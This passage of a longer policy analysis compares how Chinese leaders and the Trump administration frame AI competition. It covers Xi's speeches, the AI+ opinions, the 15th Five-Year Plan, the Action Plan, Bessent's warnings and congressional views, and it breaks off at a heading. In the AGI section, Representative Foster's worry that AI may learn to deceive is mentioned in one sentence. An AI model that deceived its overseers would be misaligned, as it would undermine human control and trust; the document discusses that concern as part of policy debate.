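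The third phrase is the most competitive. Some English versions translate it as "seize the decisive opportunity", while CSET's has "seize this critical moment and win superiority". Xi then called for breakthroughs in AI's basic theory, methods and tools, and for using AI to change how scientists in every field work. He also told officials to face up to the gaps between China and its competitors. So he wanted China to make its own advances in AI as well as apply it.

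Paul Triolo of the Asia Society, another contributor to the DigiChina collection, thinks Chinese leaders regard falling behind in AI as an existential threat. He also thinks they increasingly suspect that Washington wants AGI in order to gain and use a decisive advantage over China. Helen Toner of CSET was struck that Xinhua's readout doesn't mention large language models, AGI or superintelligence. The lecturer, Zheng Nanning, made his name in computer vision. Xi's orders on chips support Triolo's claim that American controls worried the leadership. The readout contains no direct evidence for his claim about AGI, but that doesn't refute it.

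### AI+ and the Five-Year Plan

Four months later the State Council turned "application-oriented" into instructions for every province and ministry. *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), usually known as the AI+ opinions, covers six fields: science, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, government and international cooperation. It sets three milestones:

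- **2027:** AI is deeply integrated into all six fields, and more than 70% adoption of AI agents and a new generation of smart devices.
- **2030:** Adoption passes 90%, and the "intelligent economy" becomes a major source of growth.
- **2035:** China has fully entered the stage of an intelligent economy and a smart society.

The State Council didn't explain what these percentages are percentages of. Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, a German research institute on China, treats them as aspirations. Her *China's next five-year bet on AI* describes how Beijing uses such numbers to show officials and companies where to focus their efforts, while ministries and provinces work out the details.

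The State Council wants AI to breed crops, fly farm drones, help doctors with diagnosis, keep old people company and police the internet. It encourages universities to give students course credit for contributing to open-source software. It also asks for better AI chips and very large computing clusters, so AI+ includes developing new technology as well as using what already exists. It recommends AI agents for dangerous work and for jobs that employers struggle to fill, and wants innovation to go where it will create employment.

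In the opening lines, the State Council promises "revolutionary leaps" in productive forces and deep changes in the relations of production. In Marxist theory, productive forces are a society's tools, skills and labour, and changes in them eventually transform the relations of production, or how people own property and work for one another. Taken literally, the promise is about as large a claim as a Marxist party can make for a technology, but Party documents use such language freely, and the practical instructions are much less radical.

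China's legislature adopted the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, on March 12, 2026. Analysts disagree about how prominent AI is in it. In DigiChina's *Technology in China’s 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute counts 52 mentions of AI, up from six in the previous plan, and Triolo calls AI the "organizing logic" of a broad industrial transformation. *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese business magazine Caixin, describes the plan's tone on AI as "remarkably subdued".

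The plan's text supports both readings. It has a whole part on digital technology, in which planners propose national computing hubs, government purchases of computing services and a study of whether to build extremely large clusters. They also mention exploring paths towards "general AI". But EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, a full English translation, lists 20 main indicators of progress, and none measures AI. The closest is the share of GDP from core digital industries, which planners want to raise from 10.5% to 12.5%. AI is first on a list of eight scientific frontiers, but the others include quantum technology, nuclear fusion, brain science and the deep sea.

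The plan's strongest language is about the inputs to AI. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) reports that China is promising "extraordinary measures" to lead in AI and quantum technology, but in the plan itself the phrase applies to integrated circuits, machine tools, high-end instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing. China has had to buy most of these from abroad, and AI depends most on chips and software.

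Planners also want China to get more out of the chips it has. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China writes in the DigiChina collection that local governments had rushed to build data centres without checking whether anybody needed them. By one Chinese estimate, cloud utilisation is about 28% in China and 60% in the United States. The plan puts the central government back in charge of where data centres go and encourages organisations to move to shared public clouds.

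China's leaders want AI for military and political purposes as well as economic development. The defence publisher Janes reports that the plan gives priority to the army's shift towards "intelligentised" warfare, which relies on AI, autonomous systems and networks. The planners also want AI in public security and internet governance, as the State Council did in 2017. When Chinese officials call for "controllable" AI, they can mean AI that obeys its users, contains no foreign parts or causes no political trouble for the Party.

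### Xi's speech in Shanghai

Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on July 17, 2026, his first appearance there in person. Unlike his remarks to the Politburo, the full text of the speech is public, under the title *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026).

Xi compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, each of which he credited with a giant leap in economic and social development. Amodei prefers to compare it to nuclear weapons. The difference matters because countries that industrialised early became rich and powerful, but others copied them, and a country could gain as much from using electricity as from having invented it. Xi's comparison still implies high stakes for China, because British steamships helped defeat it in the Opium War of 1839–42, from which the Party dates a "century of humiliation".

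Xi then made four observations, starting with openness. He called AI a new engine of economic growth and encouraged countries to share open-source technology so that every sector could benefit. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Schaefer finds this notable because many people had expected Chinese companies to stop giving their models away. Training models is getting more expensive, and releasing powerful ones openly is getting riskier. But free models give China a rare chance to make other countries dependent on its technology, which may be why Xi isn't ready to give them up.

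Xi's second observation, on security, was that he wanted laws, monitoring and emergency systems to keep AI under human control, and he mentioned preventing a loss of control. He then called on countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" and putting one country's security above that of others. He named nobody, but he almost certainly meant American export controls. Beijing describes those controls as an attempt to preserve technological hegemony, according to PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai*.

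Xi's own government also takes a broad view of national security. The State Council justified its 2017 plan partly on security grounds, and in the AI+ opinions it wanted AI to help with "maintaining and shaping national security". Arcesati notes media reports that Beijing may restrict access to some Chinese open-source models, perhaps to stop know-how from leaking abroad. If it does, Xi's objections on principle to such controls will be less credible.

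His third observation was that AI should respect the diversity of civilisations. This appeals to governments that don't want American companies choosing the values in their citizens' software. It also suits the Party, which wants to decide what Chinese models may say. Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, finds it hard to imagine that Beijing, despite its calls for respect for other cultures, would support Taiwan's effort to develop its own language model. Taiwan is basing the model on its own government data, minority languages and traditional characters so as to depend less on Chinese models.

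The last observation concerned global governance. Xi wanted common technical standards, an important role for the United Nations, and help for developing countries to prevent a "new historical injustice". He made three promises for the next five years:

- 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars for developing countries
- AI cooperation centres with six groups of countries, including the African Union, the Arab League and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations
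- access for 30 countries to a Chinese system that uses AI to warn of dangerous weather

The main achievement he announced was the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China had proposed a year earlier. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on July 16, among them Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos. Eight more joined soon afterwards, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, which describes the members as mostly Asian, African and Latin American. WAICO will be headquartered in Shanghai, but was still settling its leadership and governance when SESEC wrote. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the signing and told the conference that a handful of countries or companies can't govern AI.

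Schaefer thinks WAICO is meant to compete with Western-led bodies and to bring developing countries onto Chinese technology. Those countries can't afford the best American models and don't want to follow rules they had no part in writing, so she thinks China's offer is more attractive than most. But China's earlier attempts to set up organisations to govern technology have rarely done well, and she wants to see a broader membership before she believes WAICO is gaining ground.

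### The case for Beijing's approach

The best argument for Beijing's approach is that using AI widely may matter more than inventing it. The countries that gain most could be those that reorganise their factories, hospitals and offices around AI, even if they didn't build the best model.

China's workforce is shrinking. By the Five-Year Plan's figures, GDP grew by 5% in 2025 and output per worker by 6.1%, which implies that the number of workers fell by about 1%. Planners want productivity to keep growing faster than GDP until 2030, so they evidently expect fewer workers every year. In the plan's AI+ section, they propose putting robots into industries that are short of labour. China can use automation to keep its economy growing, and perhaps to care for its old people.

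China is also good at making things. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, testimony to a US House of Representatives committee, Chan (2026) says robot makers there can draw on the supply chains for electric cars, phones, batteries and sensors. The Chinese company Unitree said it made over 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. American companies have some of the best AI for controlling robots, but Chan thinks they may struggle to make as many robots.

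China's leaders have also learned not to build an economy on chips that Washington can cut off. Before 2023, Nvidia had at least 90% of the Chinese market for AI chips. By 2025, Chinese suppliers had nearly 41%, with Huawei making about half of those sales. Chan expects individual Chinese chips to remain well behind Nvidia's best, but Huawei partly makes up for this by linking many chips together, which uses more power. Slower chips with a reliable supply are enough for many of the uses Beijing has in mind.

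Adoption abroad could bring influence. Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, and Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on one of Alibaba's. At the 2025 study session, Xi called AI a potential "international public good". ChinaTalk points out that he said "international" and not "global", and offers the cynical interpretation that countries that work with China on AI will get a good deal. If developing countries train their engineers on Chinese models and adopt Chinese standards, they will have reasons to keep using Chinese models even if American ones remain somewhat better.

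The shortage of chips has probably reinforced a preference for applying AI that Chinese leaders already had. Sceptics may suspect that Beijing stresses applications because it can't win a race to AGI. Chan says the United States would have the decisive advantage if everything came down to compute and such a race. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, whereas four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. But the State Council and Xi were already stressing applications in 2017 and 2018, years before Washington restricted exports of advanced AI chips in October 2022.

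It is less clear whether the approach will work. Arcesati warns that local governments are short of money, many Chinese AI companies struggle to make a profit, and state-owned companies may be too rigid to reorganise around AI. She would judge success by output per worker rather than the number of robots in use. Automation could also worsen a problem the planners themselves identify, which is that China has strong supply and weak demand. It increases supply, and if people lose wages as a result, demand could weaken further.

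The approach also depends on the American companies being wrong about how AI will develop. If AI research speeds itself up, as Amodei expects, China could spread its AI very efficiently and still be left with inferior technology.

### High stakes without a single winner

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, contrasts Chinese and American views of AI in *How China Thinks About AI* (2026), a collection of interviews by the journalist Derek Thompson. He says Xi sees AI as something that enables a huge number of industries, which is why the main policy is AI *plus* manufacturing, science and so on. Americans, he says, have always anchored their thinking on AGI. When a model solves a famous mathematical problem or causes a safety incident, they ask whether AGI is close, while China's leaders look at new evidence without AGI already in mind.

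Thompson compares the Chinese attitude to polytheism, with AI one of several important bets alongside cars and energy. That makes AI sound less important than Sheehan thinks it is, since he also calls it "far and away" the technology that Chinese leaders care about most. The claim about Americans is also too sweeping. It fits Amodei and Altman better than it fits an official who mainly wants to sell chips.

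Xi sees more at stake in AI than ordinary competition over markets. He calls it a strategic technology leading a new scientific and industrial revolution, and in 2018 he linked it to whether China could seize the opportunities of that revolution. In the Five-Year Plan, Chinese planners see a "profound shift" in the international balance of power and want the "strategic initiative in fierce international competition". Xi was gentler in his Shanghai speech, where he said that AI should be a symphony and not a solo performance by one country. He was trying to win over foreign guests, so the instructions to his own officials are better evidence of how competitive he is.

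Even those instructions don't describe a contest that one country wins for good. Planners want China to hold "a leading or co-leading position" in more fields of science and technology by 2030, a goal that would make little sense if they expected the first country with superintelligence to dominate the rest. In the Chinese texts, the danger is that China falls behind in an industrial revolution and becomes weak and dependent, as it did in the nineteenth century. That would be a disaster for the Party, but other countries could succeed alongside China, and a late starter could still catch up.

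In *China's AI Strategy* (2025), Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute recounts that Harry Krejsa of Carnegie Mellon University asked a panel in Washington why AI hadn't already done more to destabilise relations between the United States and China. Krejsa said that if he were Xi and heard what American companies were predicting, he would find even a tenuous American lead almost intolerable. The simplest answer is that Xi didn't believe the predictions. Alternatively, he might have taken them seriously but decided to keep quiet while China was short of chips.

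## The Trump administration: a race America must win

Officials in the Trump administration agree that the United States is racing China in AI and must win, but they seldom acknowledge that they disagree about what winning would mean. Some want American companies to sell most of the world's chips and models. Others want America to have the stronger armed forces, and a few talk as though the country with the most powerful AI will prevail in everything else. Their definition of winning affects whether they see selling chips to China as good business or a disaster, and whether they think any safety rule could be worth the delay.

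### Vance in Paris

Vice President JD Vance gave the administration's first major speech on AI at an international summit in Paris on February 11, 2025. Earlier summits in the series had dealt mainly with the dangers of AI, but Vance said he had come to talk about opportunity. He said countries would win the future of AI by building power plants and chip factories, not by "hand-wringing about safety". He compared AI to the steam engine, as Xi did in Shanghai 17 months later.

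Vance wanted American AI to remain the world's "gold standard" and the United States to be other countries' preferred partner. He wanted governments to avoid heavy regulation, which he thought could kill a young industry, and he wanted AI to be free of ideological bias and to create jobs in America. He also warned governments against cheap technology from authoritarian states, citing subsidised surveillance cameras and 5G mobile networks. In his view, a country that buys such equipment lets a foreign power into its information infrastructure.

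So for Vance, winning mainly meant supplying the world with AI. This matters for security as well as profit, because a supplier can spy on its customers or cut them off. He also assured the audience that AI would never replace human beings, which is hard to reconcile with expecting AGI soon. The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's closing declaration, which China and about 60 others signed.

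Three months later Vance talked to Ross Douthat, a columnist at The New York Times, about a more frightening race than one for market share. He said he had read *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives within a few years. Douthat asked whether the government could pause development if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too, and Americans might then find themselves "enslaved" to Chinese AI.

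### The Action Plan

The White House published its main AI strategy, *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, on July 23, 2025. It was signed by Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser; David Sacks, who oversaw AI policy; and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state. They described a race for "global dominance" and compared it to the space race. They wrote that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain broad economic and military benefits.

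An ecosystem includes data centres, chips, software, developers and customers, so by this definition a country could have the most capable model and still lose. Most of the plan's 90 or so recommendations fit this definition. They would speed up permits for data centres and power lines, train electricians, encourage companies to release open models and discourage states from regulating AI heavily. The plan does not set a goal of reaching AGI or superintelligence first.

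Administration officials wanted to export the "full stack" of American AI, meaning chips, models, applications and standards, to every country willing to join an American alliance. They reasoned that if Washington refused to sell, those countries would buy from its rivals. Switching suppliers later is also hard, because developers who have written programs for Nvidia's chips use Nvidia's software and would have to rewrite and retest much of their work to move to Huawei's chips.

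America's AI Action Plan also called for the armed forces to adopt AI aggressively. To keep advanced chips from adversaries, it proposed checking where the chips end up and closing gaps in the export controls on chipmaking equipment. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth went further in a strategy memo, ordering the military to become an "AI-first" fighting force. He said that moving too slowly was riskier than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that doesn't reliably do what its makers intend.

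The Action Plan is more cautious about safety than Vance's speech. It acknowledges that developers often can't explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes it hard to rely on AI where lives are at stake. It proposes research into understanding and controlling models, and calls for the government to test how useful the most powerful ones are for cyberattacks and for making biological or chemical weapons.

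### Sacks: no runaway winner

Sacks, a venture capitalist, has explained better than anyone else in the administration why it might treat AI as a contest over markets. In August 2025 he argued on X that the best models had similar scores, companies kept overtaking one another, and models were specialising in different things. He said the "doomer" predictions had been wrong because they assumed a rapid take-off, in which the leading model improves itself, leaves the others behind and soon becomes a godlike superintelligence. He also called apocalyptic predictions of job losses as overhyped as AGI itself.

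He concluded that the situation was close to ideal, with five big American companies competing and none in control. He most feared an alliance of government and corporate power that used AI to control what people could see and say. He therefore wanted light regulation at home and American technology in as many countries as possible. That June he had estimated that China was only three to six months behind, which he took as a reason to sell more abroad before Huawei could. He added an economic reason in November 2025, when he pointed out that AI investment accounted for half of American economic growth and warned that a reversal could cause a recession.

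Sacks's evidence showed that no take-off had happened by August 2025, but not that none would happen later. He granted that things could change, and they have. The AI Futures Project estimated in November 2026 that AI was already speeding up progress at Anthropic. But Sacks could be wrong about the speed and still right that no one company will pull far ahead. Amodei believes AI is accelerating research at every leading company, and if so, they could stay close to one another. It would still be unclear whether China could keep up with them.

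Sacks still advises the president, and in late 2026 he dismissed Amodei's proposals for regulation as "regulatory capture". His view of the race had support elsewhere in the administration. In July 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, defended limited chip sales to China as a way to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. An official who thought superintelligence was near and that compute would decide who got it would have to oppose such sales.

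### Bessent: nothing else would matter

In April 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent estimated that AI would define our lives across the board in "a year, maybe 18 months" (Wall Street Journal interview, quoted in *U.S. Treasury Secretary Bessent On A.I*, 2026). In May, he called it "of utmost importance" that America keep its lead (Lawder, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, 2026).

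Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the Economic Club of New York on June 23 that the biggest danger of AI was that China would get ahead. 观察者网's *美财长大放厥词：AI的最大风险是中国超越美国* (2026), a hostile report by the Chinese news site Guancha, adds that he ranked this above safety and unemployment. Bessent described himself as one of the main people responsible for American AI policy. He also claimed that China was willing to discuss AI only because America was ahead. That may be part of the reason, but China has also promoted international AI governance to dozens of countries that have no frontier models.

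Bessent made his starkest statement on September 8, at an event held by the conservative news site Breitbart. He said that if China won, "there is no day after tomorrow", and that if it pulled away in AI, nothing else would matter. ChinaTechNews' *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026) reports the remarks in English. 华侨网's *贝森特：如果美国AI输给中国，其他一切都白搭了* (2026), a fuller account in Chinese, includes his list of what would become pointless, such as a $1.5 trillion defence budget and a missile shield.

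Taken literally, this is close to the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, since no ordinary industry could make a $1.5 trillion defence budget worthless. Bessent didn't explain how AI would do so. In Thompson's interviews, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment attributes to him the view that a superintelligent China could demolish America's cyber and nuclear capabilities and keep the country permanently subservient. That goes beyond what Bessent said at the Breitbart event. Sheehan doubts the claim, and says specialists in nuclear security find it hard to believe.

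Bessent was answering a question about how the government could build AI infrastructure quickly when so many communities oppose data centres. His warning that America could lose everything is a useful reply to residents who complain about electricity prices, water and noise. He went on to allege that Chinese propaganda was behind many of the rural protests. But he also said he didn't blame people for the backlash, and suggested that the AI companies could easily be given a D-minus for how they had dealt with local residents. He had given milder versions of the warning to financiers and television viewers, so he probably wasn't making it just to suit this audience.

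Bessent, like Sacks, attributed America's lead to technology, chips, capital and start-ups that had built up over many years, rather than to any single policy. He gave the example of Anthropic, which had grown from a handful of people during the pandemic into a company he thought might be worth $2 trillion. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk about six months before he spoke.

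Bessent and Sacks could both support faster construction and few regulations, but they disagree about what would happen if China got ahead. Sacks thinks America would lose customers and influence but could try to win them back, while Bessent speaks as if America would have no second chance.

### "Super intelligence"

President Trump disliked the name "artificial intelligence" for over a year before he changed it. On the day the Action Plan came out in July 2025, he told an audience in Washington that he didn't like "artificial" anything and that the technology was really "genius". In 2026 he and the White House ran polls on X and Truth Social about alternative names, Jira (2026) reports in *Trump says he’s renaming AI to ‘super intelligence’*.

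Trump announced at the UN General Assembly on September 22 that all American government documents, "and hopefully the world's", would now use "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence". Stan (2026) reports in *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN* that Trump thought "artificial" made the technology sound fake. Stan also cites a line reported by Fox News, "whoever wins super intelligence wins", and Trump's claim that the US has a large lead over China.

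In the same speech, Trump made light of the danger people usually associate with superintelligence. The New Indian Express' *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international regulation of AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that people who once predicted death by global warming within 12 years were now saying AI would kill everyone. The leaders of more than 20 countries had just asked for binding safety measures, but Trump told the assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control the technology. Kratsios had stated this policy in much the same language at the UN a year earlier, before Trump renamed AI.

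Two days later Xi visited the White House. That morning Trump posted that superintelligence would be a big topic but that he wanted to leave it "exactly where it is". He said China took the same position and added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Department of Justice. The News International's *Trump says Superintelligence will be a 'big topic' with Xi* (2026) connects the post with Trump's argument the week before that existing law was enough to regulate and prosecute AI companies. Xi's public remarks did not match Trump's description of China's position. He spoke of a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control", according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026).

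The two governments also gave different accounts of the new name for AI. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry said it "attaches importance" to Trump's choice, which falls short of adopting the term, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026).

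Chinese officials and state media still use the old term, "artificial intelligence". In a speech in New York on November 10, Bessent spoke of a new dialogue with China on "superintelligence". Shi and Liu (2026) called it a dialogue on "artificial intelligence" in *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua. Beijing has little reason to change, since the old term is in its laws, its plans and the name of its main AI policy.

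Trump was almost certainly choosing a label, not announcing a conclusion about the technology. He said the new name "sounds much better" and is more accurate, and he applied it to all AI, including systems that nobody thinks are smarter than people. He didn't cite new evidence that AI had surpassed the best humans, or change his policy as though it had.

The change still makes American policy harder to interpret. Companies such as OpenAI and Meta use "superintelligence" for what they hope to build, but an American document that promises leadership in SI may now refer either to that or to ordinary AI, such as chatbots for tax offices. Similarly, "whoever wins super intelligence wins" could be a claim about a decisive advantage or just a slogan for the AI industry.

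### Trump in Shenzhen

On November 19 Trump told leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) in Shenzhen, China, that AI was the greatest technological change since the industrial revolution, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026). He sounded more worried than he had at the UN. He said the technology was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that governments had to manage very carefully, and that it "may be too super".

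None of this made him more willing to accept rules. He said the United States opposed anything that would "control and stifle SI" and wouldn't allow it. Reports differ on what kind of regulation he opposed. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which relies on White House press pool reports, says he opposed any "robust" regulation, while Anadolu's Turkish version says "globalist" regulation. Opposing "robust" regulation would rule out strong American laws as well as international ones, while opposing only "globalist" regulation would leave Congress free to act. His remarks in September suggest that he wanted neither strong American laws nor international ones.

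Trump accepts restrictions on AI that he thinks protect America's lead, but objects to those that might slow American companies down. Days before the speech, his administration moved to stop several countries from giving Chinese companies remote access to advanced chips, as Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) notes, and in June it restricted some American models.

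Bessent seems more willing to discuss safety with Beijing. In his New York speech, he said he expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). His interest is notable because he has been the most alarmed of the president's senior officials about losing to China. That alarm may help explain it, since someone who thinks AI could make a defence budget worthless has more reason to worry about accidents it might cause.

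### A race with no finishing line

The administration has a good reason not to commit to one definition of winning. Nobody knows whether AI will be more like electricity or more like nuclear weapons, and much of the Action Plan would help either way. Power stations, chip factories and skilled electricians are useful if AI is an ordinary industry and may be essential if superintelligence is close, so officials who disagree about AI's future can still agree on them now.

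The administration also has a serious argument for resisting regulation. If America leads because many private companies can raise money and try things quickly, rules that slow them down weaken the country's main advantage. Legislators are also bad at predicting what a technology will need, and a law about today's models could be out of date within a year. International rules would also be open to cheating. In the United States, journalists, courts and disgruntled employees might expose a company that broke an agreement, but the Chinese government could hide a violation more easily, and inspectors would struggle to tell from outside what a data centre was training. The Action Plan also complained that Chinese companies had used international bodies to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance.

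Critics reply that officials keep invoking a race without saying where it ends. The Action Plan compares AI to the space race, in which President Kennedy set the goal of landing a man on the Moon and bringing him home before the end of the 1960s. In July 1969 everyone could see that America had done it. No comparable event would show that America had won in AI. There will always be a rival somewhere behind, so officials can put off any safety measure indefinitely.

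The vagueness also hides conflicts between policies, especially over chip sales to China. If officials don't know what the lead is for, they can't decide how much of it to give up. Aschenbrenner, for example, wanted a long lead partly to allow time for safety checks. Trump says America has a large lead, but he has not offered to use any of it for that purpose.

The administration could answer that rivalries between great powers rarely have a finish line. American presidents didn't specify in advance what would count as the end of the Cold War, but their policy of staying stronger than the Soviet Union was still workable.

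This is a reasonable defence of Vance's speech and Sacks's policy, since market shares rise and fall and officials can measure them every year. It doesn't work for Bessent's claim that there is no day after tomorrow for the loser. That claim implies the race has an end, so the government should be able to say what would mark it and how close China is to reaching it.

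## Congress: rivalry with China, jobs, and a growing minority worried about superintelligence

Pete Ricketts, a Republican senator from Nebraska, has said that the finish line in the AI race with China is far less clear than it was for the Moon landing, and suggested that it might be AGI. Most members of Congress who discuss AI worry about China or about harm to workers, children and consumers. Only a small minority say much about AGI or human extinction. A member can have all of these concerns at once, but they lead to different laws.

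### Competing with China

Members of both parties want the United States to stay ahead of China in AI, though they differ on what it would lose by falling behind. Andy Barr, a Kentucky Republican, told NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, that AI was a matter of economic competitiveness and national security as well as "a China issue". Brett Guthrie, another Kentucky Republican, thinks winning is as important as the dollar's position as the world's reserve currency. That position lets America borrow cheaply and impose powerful sanctions, but it doesn't let Washington dictate to Beijing. Elissa Slotkin, a Democratic senator from Michigan, says AI raises some of the same questions as nuclear weapons. Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican, thinks that if America falls behind China, all other risks will seem tame.

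Concern about China mostly leads to bills about chips, such as the remote access bill that the House passed in January 2026. In April, senators introduced a bill on exports of technology that adversaries could turn into weapons. LegiScan's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) lists that bill as bipartisan. Members who back such bills disagree with the administration officials who wanted Chinese developers to depend on American chips.

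The most ambitious proposal came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress set up to monitor relations with China. In November 2024 it recommended that the US race to AGI through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. It wanted the government to sign long-term contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies and give AI top priority in defence procurement. Congress did not create the programme, and private companies went on building the strongest models with their investors' money.

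### Jobs, children and electricity bills

Other members talk mainly about AI's effects on the people they represent. Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, complained to NOTUS about chatbots that send children dangerous messages, extreme concentrations of wealth and the cost of data centres. Chellie Pingree, a Maine Democrat, said members can't just call themselves pro-business when large numbers of their constituents are losing their jobs.

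In August 2026 Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, and two colleagues introduced a bill to tax large AI companies and spend the money on creating jobs. *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), published by his House office, warns of unemployment on the scale of the Great Depression. Anyone who expects AI to cause that much unemployment also expects it to be very capable, whether or not they call it AGI.

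Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, want to halt the construction of data centres until Congress passes laws to limit environmental damage, hold down electricity bills, prevent job losses and share AI companies' wealth. According to *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*, the bill would also ban exports of AI chips to any country without similar protections. The ban would cover China and could cover many allies, so this bill about domestic harms might restrict chip sales more than most bills about China do.

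Some of these concerns have strong Republican support. The Take It Down Act, which prohibits publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, passed the House 409 to 2 and became law in 2025. That summer, House Republicans tried to impose a ten-year ban on most state and local AI regulation. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* reports that three Republican senators, Marsha Blackburn, Josh Hawley and Rand Paul, asked their leader to drop the idea. The Senate then rejected the ban 99 to 1.

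### AGI and extinction

A few members expect AI to equal or surpass human beings, and some of them fear the consequences. Three of the most worried are Democrats with technical training. Bill Foster of Illinois, a physicist, worked with neural networks in the 1990s. He has become much more worried in recent years because many living organisms evolved to deceive, and he sees a parallel with AI. Ted Lieu of California, who has a degree in computer science, has said that AI could literally destroy the world. Don Beyer of Virginia, who enrolled in a master's programme in machine learning in his seventies, argues that even a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction is too large to ignore, an argument that applies even if AGI is far off or unlikely.

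Hawley of Missouri is the best-known Republican in this minority. He has said that "Americanism and the transhumanist revolution cannot coexist". In September 2025 he and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a bill that would require developers to submit their most advanced models to government testing. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) lists a penalty of at least $1 million a day for violations. It also lists cosponsors from only two states, only one of whom sits on the 28-member committee that received the bill.

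Fear of AI can also be a reason to race. Bruce Westerman, an Arkansas Republican, has wondered whether humanity would have been better off if it had never discovered AI. But he thinks that because it is too late to go back, what matters now is who wins the race.

### Two attempts to count

One researcher tried to measure how common these views are in Congress using AI models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched the web for each member's public statements on AI. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, then scored each member on how seriously they took AGI, how much they worried about human extinction, and how much they focused on competition with China. The researcher compared these scores with a standard measure of how liberal or conservative each member is.

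Claude found no substantial quotes from 151 members. Only about 20 members seemed to take AGI seriously, with no obvious link to ideology. Party mattered more for concern about extinction, since most of the members who worried most about it were Democrats. The most conservative members were more likely than the most progressive ones to see AI only as a contest with China.

In June 2026 NOTUS published a survey by Anusha Mathur, one of its editors, who sorted members of Congress into "critical", "positive" and "mixed". A member who had sponsored safeguards or spoken sceptically about AI usually counted as critical, and one who wanted deregulation to speed up AI as positive. Mathur found enough material to classify 256 members, then emailed every member to ask if they agreed. Ten gave interviews, 38 sent statements, and Mathur changed some of the labels. In the final version, nearly 70% of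 Republicans were positive and nearly 60% of Democrats were critical. Fewer than 15% of either party took the opposite position.

Both results can be right, because the first survey measured belief in AGI and the second mostly measured support for regulation. Mace and Sanders both take AGI seriously, but she wants to get ahead of China and he wants to stop. Someone who thinks AGI is a fantasy can still want strict rules because of electricity prices. The researcher's list of members who take AGI seriously actually has 21 names: ten Republicans, ten Democrats and Sanders. Six of the Republicans worried mainly or only about the race against China, compared with one Democrat, Slotkin. Members of both parties expect AGI, but they tend to divide by party over what to do about it.

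The figure of 20 is only a rough guide. The researcher checked many of the quotes and found them largely accurate, but warned that the scores were noisy. The list includes Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, with a quote calling AI probably one of the century's most consequential technologies, which someone could say without expecting AGI. It omits Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat who told a hearing in 2025 that the first country to build superintelligence would probably be the superpower of the century, and Casar, who has since sponsored a bill to ban superintelligence. Members may also hold views they haven't stated in public.

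The NOTUS survey covers fewer than half the members and relies on one journalist's judgement. Mathur's emails also affected the result, because anxious Democratic staff called to say that "critical" was too simple, and Mathur moved about a dozen of their bosses to "mixed". One was Dave Min of California, who had warned that AI's effects could lead to "a revolution" but then sent a statement that also praised its innovations. Without those changes, the share of critical Democrats would have been about nine percentage points higher. Still, the difference between the parties is so large that a few dozen mistakes wouldn't remove it.

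The division is fairly new. In 2024 House leaders appointed 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats to a task force on AI, and all 24 endorsed its 85 recommendations. Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, blames President Trump's hands-off policy for ending that cooperation. Republicans blame Democrats for wanting rules that would stifle innovation, but none of the Republicans Mathur talked to opposed all regulation.

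### The hearing of June 25, 2025

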